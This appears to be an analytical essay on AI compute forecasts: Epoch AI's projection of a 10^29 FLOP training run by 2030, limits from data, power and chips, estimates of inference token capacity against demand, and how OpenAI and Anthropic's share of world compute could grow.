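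Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that the shortage will be much worse than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because most large models are now mixtures of experts, which need more data. Citing measurements from January 2025, he reported that a model using one in eight of its parameters for each token does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a conventional model, and a model using one in 32 does best with six times as many. Meta had also found that the best ratio for Llama 3.1 was 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure. At six times that ratio, the one-in-32 model would need 240 tokens per active parameter. The table shows how many trillions of tokens each ratio requires.

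| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Run of 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, Chinchilla rule | 20 | 115 | 410 | 580 |
| Conventional, Llama 3.1's ratio | 40 | 160 | 580 | 820 |
| One in 8 parameters active | 120 | 280 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| One in 32 parameters active | 240 | 400 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In a 2023 experiment that Nesov cites, using the same data five times was nearly as good as having five times as much, and using it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. He thought 100 trillion tokens used 14 times might be just enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, "but probably not that well". One reader replied that even this may be optimistic, because the experiment used datasets of under a trillion tokens. A much larger dataset already explains the same facts many times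 in different words, so repeating it would teach the model less.

Nesov and Epoch AI largely agree on how much text there is but disagree on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The feasibility study's 500 trillion tokens amount to 100 trillion good tokens read five times, because Epoch AI's fivefold penalty for quality and fivefold bonus for repetition cancel out. At 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same text supports a run one twelfth as large, about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that sparse models could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less, but set the point aside because researchers understood such models poorly.

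Nesov seems to be right about the ratio, but his argument doesn't show that training compute is limited. A developer short of text can still use more compute by training a model with more active parameters on the same tokens, and Epoch AI calculates that the returns to extra compute then fall only slowly. The shortage does make a run of 10²⁹ FLOP less worthwhile, which could make it harder to fund.

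Much then depends on reinforcement learning, the most obvious use for extra compute when text runs short. Nesov doubted that it adds new abilities. In one experiment he cites, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when allowed a few attempts at a problem, but worse when allowed many, with the crossover somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training had mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. Progress since then is hard to reconcile with a low limit on what reinforcement learning can add. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Larger base models probably contributed too, so the faster gains don't show how far reinforcement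 learning can scale.

### How likely the limits make 2 × 10²⁹

| Limit in 2030 | Supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

The lowest limit determines how large a training run can be, and Epoch AI judged that this would probably be power, followed by chips. It called a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely to be feasible, which seems too strong given its estimates. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is exactly in the middle of the range for power across several sites. Unless the distribution is skewed, there is roughly an even chance that power alone will fall short, and the other limits can only make the run less likely to be feasible. The better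 argument for "likely" is that Epoch AI made its power forecast deliberately cautious. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, half the size, is also a considerably safer prediction.

### What Epoch AI considers likely

*AI in 2030* extends each trend separately and then checks whether the results are consistent. It projects that the largest training run will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would have taken the largest cluster of 2020 over 3,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster would cost about $200 billion, though its online summary gives "over $100B". Both figures are plausible extrapolations of the same trend. The cost of the largest clusters has grown 1.9× a year, and Nesov estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. Six years of growth gives about $190 billion to $240 billion, and five years gives $100 billion to $125 billion. Any one model would cost much less,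 in the billions, because the cluster would then be used for other work.

The largest run would need about 10 GW of power. The earlier feasibility study estimated only 6 GW for twice the compute because it assumed runs would become three times as long. By 2025, reports suggested that frontier training had settled at around two months. If runs stay as short as Llama 3.1's 72 days, the feasibility study's method gives about 9 GW for 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the newer projection.

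AI developers are expected to pay for this growth in compute with revenue. The leading developers' revenue had been growing 2× to 3× a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that trend continues. The total depends heavily on the growth rate, since five years at 2× multiplies revenue by 32 and five years at 3× multiplies it by 243. Investors can also provide money ahead of revenue, as they have so far, but Epoch AI found spending plans that supported the compute trend only until 2028.

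The projection depends on several assumptions:

- Models keep improving as compute grows, and compute remains the scarcest input.
- Developers already have the algorithms they need for larger runs, or find them on the way.
- Either synthetic data or images and video can replace scarce text.
- Inference grows alongside training without crowding it out.
- No breakthrough in chips or algorithms makes such large runs unnecessary.

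The first is the one investors care about, and the evidence from GPT-4.5 can be read in two ways. Epoch AI found that the model's benchmark scores were about as good as its extra compute predicted, but it was still a commercial disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

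Epoch AI names three kinds of change that could most credibly make its projection wrong: a shift in what it calls societal coordination, such as a loss of investor confidence or tight regulation; a bottleneck in the supply of chips or energy; and a change in how AI is produced, above all the automation of AI research itself. Bottlenecks can only slow growth, but greater enthusiasm among investors could speed it up. The report cites an economic model in which a large enough training run could automate all work, and the optimal level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. Automated research would speed up progress in capabilities, perhaps with no increase in FLOP, although Epoch AI thinks better algorithms would encourage developers to buy more compute.

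### Which baseline gives 10²⁹

*AI in 2030* describes its projected run as using 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. That increase reaches 10²⁹ FLOP only from a baseline of 10²⁶. The largest known model when *AI in 2030* came out was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1,000 times that is 5 × 10²⁹. A baseline of 10²⁶ better fits the start of 2025, when Grok 3 became the first model Epoch AI placed above that level. The table compounds growth from both baselines over five years.

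| Growth per year | From 10²⁶ FLOP | From 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4's line passes 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ | spring 2031 |
| 4× | 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁹ | spring 2029 |
| 5× | 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | autumn 2028 |

The 10²⁹ FLOP projection is lower than Epoch AI's growth rates imply. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would have to grow only 2.9× a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2030, well below the 4× to 5× that Epoch AI calls likely. Growth of 5× a year would produce a training run 16 times larger by that date, but training runs would probably reach the power limit first.

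Nesov forecast a slowdown, but his figures also lead to a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. He expected developers to build training systems costing about $140 billion in 2028, each able to train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Keeping up the pace would require $770 billion by 2030, which he thought nobody would spend unless AI had become far more valuable by then. Without that spending, growth would drop from about 3.5× a year to the 1.4× that comes from better chips at constant spending. Two years of growth at 1.4× would take 5 × 10²⁸ to almost exactly 10²⁹. He and Epoch AI therefore disagree mainly about the 2030s and about whether the funding will be available by 2028.

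### Progress toward 10²⁹ since 2025

Growth in the largest pretraining runs paused in 2025. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new GPT generation had used less than its predecessor. According to Transformer, this was mainly because chips were scarce and other methods needed less compute. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible", and reasoning training offered similar gains for much less compute. He did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If he was right, reaching 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of 3.2× to 4.6× a year, depending on when in 2027 the run took place. Developers disclose little about their runs, so one may already have passed 10²⁷ without outsiders knowing. The projection also counts reinforcement learning, so total training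 compute could have kept growing while pretraining paused.

The feasibility study overestimated how much AI capacity one developer could use. It assumed the largest company would have a third of the total, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With that share of the 30 GW, a developer that put 80% of its capacity into one run would have 2.4 to 3.6 GW for it instead of 8 GW. By the study's method, this is enough for roughly 10²⁹ FLOP if runs become as long as the study assumed, and about a third of that if they don't. However, the leading developers' shares are rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending as growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, faster than the 2.5× growth in new chip capacity.

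Data center construction is the most encouraging evidence for the projection. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be capable of 225 runs the size of GPT-4 each month by the end of 2027. If Microsoft used the whole site for one model, it would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in about 22 months, or 11 with 8-bit numbers, which is too slow, but not by much. Finishing in 90 days would take about 16 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. The largest known site has 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site would then have to grow about 1.7× a year to reach 16 million by the autumn of 2030, which is slower than the 2.2× a year that Hyperion's schedule implies. A developer that linked several sites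 would need fewer chips at each, but it would still have to take all of them away from paying users and research for three months. OpenAI was unwilling to do that with half of its GPUs in 2025.

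## How many tokens the world's chips can serve

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need chips that developers also use to serve customers, so growth in inference affects how much compute is left for training. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's newest Nvidia chips, if they did nothing else, could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests or 500 million for very long ones. They estimate that this capacity is more than tripling each year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes articles in this series as informal and as the views of their authors, but Emberson and Sevilla give enough detail for others to check their calculation.

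### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The estimate assumes that every request goes to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. It runs on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, either GB200s or the newer GB300s. A standard request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and each user must receive at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the speed of current services.

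A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, an 8,000-token prompt takes 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations a second, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory, which takes 0.9 milliseconds no matter how many prompts they process together. With 100 prompts, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and moving the data takes about 1, so computation limits the speed of prefill.

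In the second stage, decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips must fetch all 500 gigabytes of parameters again. A rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so a 1,000-token answer takes at least 868 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user takes well under a millisecond, so memory bandwidth limits this stage.

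Operators get around much of this by batching, which means writing answers for many users together. One pass through the parameters then produces a token for each of them. An extra user adds only about half a millisecond per answer, the time needed to fetch the stored results of reading that user's prompt (the KV cache). Operators also let the chips read new prompts while memory is busy with old answers, so the slower of the two resources sets the pace. For *B* users, the time for a full batch in milliseconds is

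time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

The two expressions are equal at about 870 users. The table applies the formula to a GB200 rack running exactly to specification.

| Users at once | Time per batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 s | 11,000 | 1,144 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 s | 667,000 | 133 |

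The rack's total output rises almost in proportion to the number of users, up to 870. Beyond that, total output stays flat and everyone's answers get slower. With 25,000-token prompts, output levels off at only 130 users.

Real systems show the same trade-off at much lower speeds. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmark group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests at once, it generated 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 per user. Ninety percent of requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds at the lower load and within 9.2 seconds at the higher one.

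The calculation also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed for a given number of users and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 where memory is the limit. With attention modeled in more detail, the theoretical output of a GB200 rack is a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

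### From one rack to the world

Chips rarely reach the speeds on their specification sheets, so Emberson and Sevilla calibrated the model on 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *About InferenceX* describes it as open and independent of chip vendors. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds on each step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with one another. These corrections cut the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack.

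By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. If each produced 400,000 tokens a second, together they would produce about 19 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI calculates the two types separately and gets about 20 billion. These racks hold about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the estimate is also a rough guide to how many tokens a second the world could produce if 40% of all that power were used to serve users, though older chips are less efficient at inference.

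Extrapolating from the benchmark to a full rack is the weakest part of this calculation. Before calibration, the model overestimated the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in runs with high output, but even the largest of those used far fewer chips than a full rack. MLCommons's highest Vera Rubin figure is about an eighth of 400,000. A heavier model or longer prompts could explain the gap, but a full-rack test of Kimi itself would be better evidence than the extrapolation.

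Specifications can also understate performance. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two racks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger open model. Based on its specifications, the GB300 should deliver at most 1.25 times the GB200's performance per dollar, but the best measured result was 2.31 times. The GB300's larger memory allowed an efficient arrangement of the model that would not fit on the GB200.

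Longer prompts lower the output sharply. The model gives 6 billion output tokens a second for 25,000-token prompts and 500 million for 128,000-token ones, a fortieth of the figure for short requests. The drop is this large partly because these figures count only output. The chips also have to process the input, which is 128 tokens per output token in the longest requests, compared with 8 in the short ones. If input tokens are included, total capacity falls from 180 billion tokens a second to about 65 billion, a factor of less than three.

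### Demand for tokens

This difference in counting affects comparisons of supply with demand. Google reported serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, which very likely includes input tokens, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures have been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI compares the 5 billion with its figures for output tokens and finds enough capacity for short and medium prompts. If Exponential View also counts input, as seems likely, there was enough capacity for the longest prompts too. The last column of the table shows how long demand growing 10× a year would take to catch up with supply growing 3.4× a year, counting from early 2026.

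| Prompt length (tokens) | Output capacity (billion per second) | Input and output (billion per second) | Multiple of world use | Years until demand catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 180 | 36 | 3.3 |
| 25,000 | 6 | 156 | 31 | 3.2 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 65 | 13 | 2.4 |

These margins shrink if the typical model is larger than Kimi. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi. Emberson and Sevilla guess that OpenAI has a 50% gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. If all the world's traffic went to such a model, demand would catch up with capacity in about two years with short prompts and in little more than one year with the longest. But Google produces many of its tokens for search summaries, which hardly need a trillion-parameter model.

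Epoch AI also estimates what software engineers might use if they all worked like today's heaviest users. There are about 30 million of them (estimates range from 20 to 50 million), and 47% of developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey used AI daily. That makes about 14 million people. For how much each would use, there are two clues:

- Meta's 85,000 employees went through 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per person per day. With 25 input tokens for each output token, that is roughly 1 million output tokens.
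- Apple reportedly allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. This buys about 5 million output tokens, with their input, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi.

Fourteen million engineers at Meta's rate would need about 160 million output tokens a second, which the article rounds to 200 million. At Apple's limit, they would need about 800 million from Opus or 4 billion from Kimi. The Kimi figure is two thirds of the capacity for 25,000-token prompts, and another year of growth at the rate of the other proxies would take it well past supply. But demand would only be that high if the average engineer worldwide spent as much as some engineers at one rich company are allowed to. The Meta figure could be too low, since it averages in employees who don't write code.

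Emberson and Sevilla conclude that the world's Blackwell chips would struggle to meet this demand with 128,000-token prompts. This follows only if engineers keep generating as many output tokens as before while their prompts become five times longer. If their total use stayed the same, Meta's 24 million tokens a day per engineer would include only about 180,000 output tokens. The 14 million engineers would need 30 million output tokens a second, far below the 500 million available.

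### What the model leaves out

The model treats every prompt as new, but a coding agent resends most of the same text at each step, with a little added. If the results from earlier steps are still in memory, the chips can skip processing most of the prompt. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the input is reused when it converts Apple's budget into tokens, but assumes no reuse when it estimates supply. Reusing 80% of a long prompt would save between 64% and 80% of the arithmetic in the first stage. The saving can fall below 80% because the new tokens still have to be related to the old ones. The 500 million figure is therefore probably too low for agents.

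Reusing stored results takes memory, though. By the model's figures, the results for a 128,000-token conversation take up about 4.5 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can hold about 2,900 such conversations alongside the parameters. SemiAnalysis points out that operators therefore have to move stored results to slower memory or disks, and that fixed-length tests like those used for the calibration don't capture this.

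Kimi is also an imperfect stand-in for frontier models. It scores 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Nobody outside the companies with closed models knows how many of today's tokens come from models larger than Kimi.

Efficiency gains are harder to allow for. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that. Even so, a decline at the low end of the range would nearly offset a tenfold rise in demand from users who want only today's quality. But better and cheaper models also attract new uses, so progress that eases the shortage for old tasks adds to total demand. A shortage would then mainly raise the price of access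 to the best models, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones.

The growth rate of supply also needs some adjustment. Emberson and Sevilla found that the world's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4× a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1×, and they extended the lower rate to 2032. But new chip capacity has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, so growth in the total should fall toward that rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses the index that includes memory and the links between chips, and its result is a reason to adjust the rate upward. Arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6× in that year, so each unit of it could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

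If capacity for short requests grew 2.5× a year over the five years to the end of 2030, it would reach about 2 trillion tokens a second. It would reach about 9 trillion at 3.4× a year and 41 trillion at 4.6×. The highest rate is based on a single year's growth, and chip makers may not be able to improve memory and communication that much faster than arithmetic every year. All three rates are less than half the growth in demand, so the choice of rate affects when a general shortage would begin more than whether one would.

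### The shortage of 2026

Some users hit usage limits long before the world could have run out of chips. In late March 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reported reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic said sessions would reach their limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. It had already lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant Codex surged.

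Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, attributed usage limits to flat subscription pricing. A customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same subscription. Heim thought companies preferred rationing to raising prices, though he expected prices to rise eventually. Usage limits therefore indicate scarcity at a given price, and some would exist even if chips were plentiful.

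A single developer can run short of computing power even when the world has spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If 40% of them served users, they would have about a twelfth of the computing power of the Blackwell racks in the model. At the same efficiency, OpenAI could answer 25,000-token prompts at about 500 million tokens a second with a model like Kimi, but at only about 130 million with one as costly as GPT-5.5, which is below even the lowest estimate for the world's software engineers. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI. Heim noted that a company can't easily order the right amount in advance, because unused data centers are ruinously expensive.

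In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for chips as outstripping supply. That describes the hardware market, not whether subscribers were still hitting usage limits as quickly as in the spring. Demand inside the laboratories was growing. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month. This growth must slow soon, since a year at that pace would multiply usage by about 4,000. But it shows how quickly a developer's own staff can compete with its customers for chips.

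By then, other researchers at Epoch AI were asking whether a glut might follow. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used forecasts of memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips companies could build. Operating nonstop, these chips could run the best current models for as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure would be 8 billion. If a fifth of the compute served paying users at today's prices, revenue would be 2.6 to 5.3 times what current growth implies for the end of 2027.

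Li and Bye's result conflicts less with the shortage than it appears to. In May, Emberson and Sevilla extrapolated the growth in tokens. In October, Li and Bye compared supply with revenue, which grows more slowly than tokens because the price per token keeps falling. Companies could therefore sell every token their chips produce and still earn too little to pay for the chips.

### Whether inference crowds out training

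Heim told Scientific American that, according to recent reports, roughly 60% of AI companies' compute went to research and development, which leaves about 40% for serving users. He preferred this division to the usual one between training and inference because much research compute goes to experiments. Training can also involve inference, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes this inference inside a laboratory from inference for customers. Reinforcement learning therefore needs memory bandwidth, just as serving users does.

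Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Epoch AI) suggests that neither training nor inference should dominate compute use for long. Developers can often get the same performance from a model by using more compute to train it and less to run it, or the reverse. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets it cut inference tenfold, it will use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20 while users get equally good answers.

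The argument also works when the exchange rate is uneven. Suppose that multiplying training compute *T* by 10^β allows a developer to divide inference compute *I* by 10^α. A small step in this direction adds compute in proportion to β × T and saves it in proportion to α × I. At the lowest total, the two must be equal:

β × T = α × I

Training's share of the total is then α / (α + β). For instance, if one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, a laboratory with 300 units of compute should put 200 into training and 100 into inference. Starting from an equal split of 150 each, a small shift toward training would cut the total to about 283.

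Erdil used Villalobos and Atkinson's Epoch AI review, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, for the exchange rates. The table shows the largest trade-off they found for each technique, in orders of magnitude, and the training share that trade-off would imply if the rate were constant over the whole range.

| Technique | Training | Inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
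| Removing parameters after training | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

The shares are all between about a third and two thirds, and Heim's 60% is in that range. Inference would use ten times as much compute as training only if the exchange rate were far outside the range in the review.

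The argument fails once developers have used up the trade-offs. Most techniques cover only about one order of magnitude in each direction. Developers can combine them, but a company that has already reduced its models' inference compute as far as it can has no further savings to make. The first technique in the table, training a smaller model on more data, also becomes harder if text runs short. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana and Frankle) calculates that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

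It can also fail in the short run, because a developer has to choose a model's size before knowing how many people will use it. When demand surged in early 2026, Anthropic's models were already trained, so it could only ration use, lower the default amount of thinking or steer people to smaller models. Erdil acknowledges that his calculation assumes perfect foresight, and that tighter memory limits on inference or the falling price of compute could shift the balance somewhat.

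A company that uses equal compute for training and inference over each model's lifetime will still use more for training at any given time if its total compute is growing, because training comes first. If it trains each model a year before serving it and its compute triples every year, it will use three times as much for training as for inference, a training share of 75%. With a lag of six months, the share is 63%. Inference should therefore gain share as growth slows. This would be a reason to expect a more even split in 2030 than in 2026, unless reinforcement learning or automated research uses the compute that would otherwise go to inference.

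Most forecasts for 2030 are about as imprecise as that. *AI in 2030* assumes that inference grows alongside training without crowding it out. Erdil predicts only that neither will exceed the other by a factor of ten or more, so inference could take anywhere from about 9% to 91% of their combined compute. Li and Bye's 20% for paying users is a deliberately conservative assumption for chips built through 2027.

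How developers split their compute has a fairly small effect on the size of the largest training run. If the share for research and training fell from 60% to 20% by 2030, developers would have a third as much compute for that work as they would if the share stayed at 60%. With compute growing 5× a year, this would delay a training run of a given size by about eight months. With growth of only 2.5× a year, the delay would be about 14 months.

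## How long OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world's chip supply

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently added compute faster than the industry has added chips. They can do this because other companies still use most of the world's AI chips, which leaves the two room to increase their share. Once they hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. When that happens depends on how much faster their compute is growing than the world's, and analysts know neither growth rate very precisely.

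### Shares of world compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. Its data centers had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI converted these figures into chips by assuming that each year's additions had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. He estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the two years. Capacity roughly quadrupled each year while power roughly tripled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

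The evidence on the other developers is weaker. The main source for Anthropic is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its rival's capacity at 1.4 GW. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how they divide their chips between their AI labs, cloud customers and advertising systems. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last two columns show each developer's share of the world's operating compute, using the high estimate of 16 million and the low estimate of 12 million.

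| Developer | Median | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% or 24% of the total, and all five had 38% or 51%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and non-language uses such as recommendation feeds, image generation and biology.

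It is less certain that the two companies are steadily outgrowing the world's chip supply. OpenAI's compute equalled about 6% of all AI chips sold to date at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and 9% at the end of 2025, so its share rose in only one of the two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second estimate, which divides OpenAI's cloud spending ($6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025) by the price of a chip-hour. It gives nearly the same compute for the end of 2025 but more for the end of 2024, so growth in 2025 comes out at 3.2× instead of 4.5×. The world's stock of chips tripled that year, so by this estimate OpenAI's compute grew only slightly faster. Epoch AI trusts the power figures behind the first estimate more because they come directly from OpenAI. The evidence for Anthropic is clearer, since its compute grew more than fivefold in 2025 from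 an estimated 209,000 H100-equivalents.

### How fast a 20% share grows

You's example starts with OpenAI and Anthropic holding 20% of the world's compute. Their share after *t* years is

share = 20% × (their growth factor / the world's growth factor)^*t*

If OpenAI and Anthropic's compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, their share rises by a third every year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. But the two companies would struggle to sustain this growth before they held all the world's compute, because they would need a growing share of each year's new chips.

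| Year | Share of all compute at year's end | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new compute, which is impossible.

The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. New world capacity has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. If total capacity also grew at that rate, the two companies would need 40% of new compute in the first year, 64% in the second and all of it in the third. If total capacity still grew 2.5× a year but the companies grew 3× instead of 4×, they would not need all of the new compute until the ninth year.

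Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave figures near the faster end in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He estimated that the two companies were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026, and that contracts already signed would give them 40% to 50% in 2027. He expected the industry to add roughly 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. If each company ends 2026 with 6 GW and triples its capacity every year, they would together have 36 GW at the end of 2027 and 108 GW at the end of 2028. They would need about half of the capacity added in 2027 and slightly more than all of it in 2028. Patel called even a combined 100 GW by the end of 2028 "a very aggressive goal".

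Price is likely to slow OpenAI and Anthropic before physical supply does. According to Patel, compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it can outbid almost anyone. But anyone who owns chips can already make money by running a free Chinese model on them, and Google, Meta and Amazon have their own uses for chips. Patel thought the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of new compute. If those are yearly rates, 100 GW would cost $2.5 trillion to $5 trillion a year, against $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion at current prices. The companies could afford to bid that high only if they kept selling their best models, which regulation or their own caution might prevent.

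Some of this bidding has already happened. You reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026. Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. The deal moved about 2% of the world's operating compute from xAI to Anthropic without adding to the total.

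### Room inside each company's fleet

Even if its share of world compute stays fixed, a company can also grow its training runs faster than its total compute by giving each run a larger part of that compute. A frontier run using 2.5% of the world's operating capacity takes about 400,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year served customers, so a run of this size would use nearly half of what remained for research.

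If runs grow 5× a year and OpenAI's fleet grows 4×, the largest run's share of the fleet grows 1.25× a year and would fill the research half in about three and a half years. If the fleet's growth fell to 2.5×, that share would double every year and fill the research half in just over a year. A company can therefore keep scaling its largest run after its total compute slows, but only briefly, and by taking compute from experiments. Epoch AI had earlier found that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, far more than final training runs did.

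### The cost of keeping up 4× growth

Without spare chips to take over, a company can grow its compute 4× a year only if the industry's compute also grows 4× a year. A dollar buys about 1.4× as much compute each year, so spending on AI chips and data centers would have to grow nearly 2.9× a year (4 / 1.4). You puts this spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so it would have to reach about $3 trillion in 2028, $8 trillion in 2029 and $23 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is around a fifth of today's world output. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

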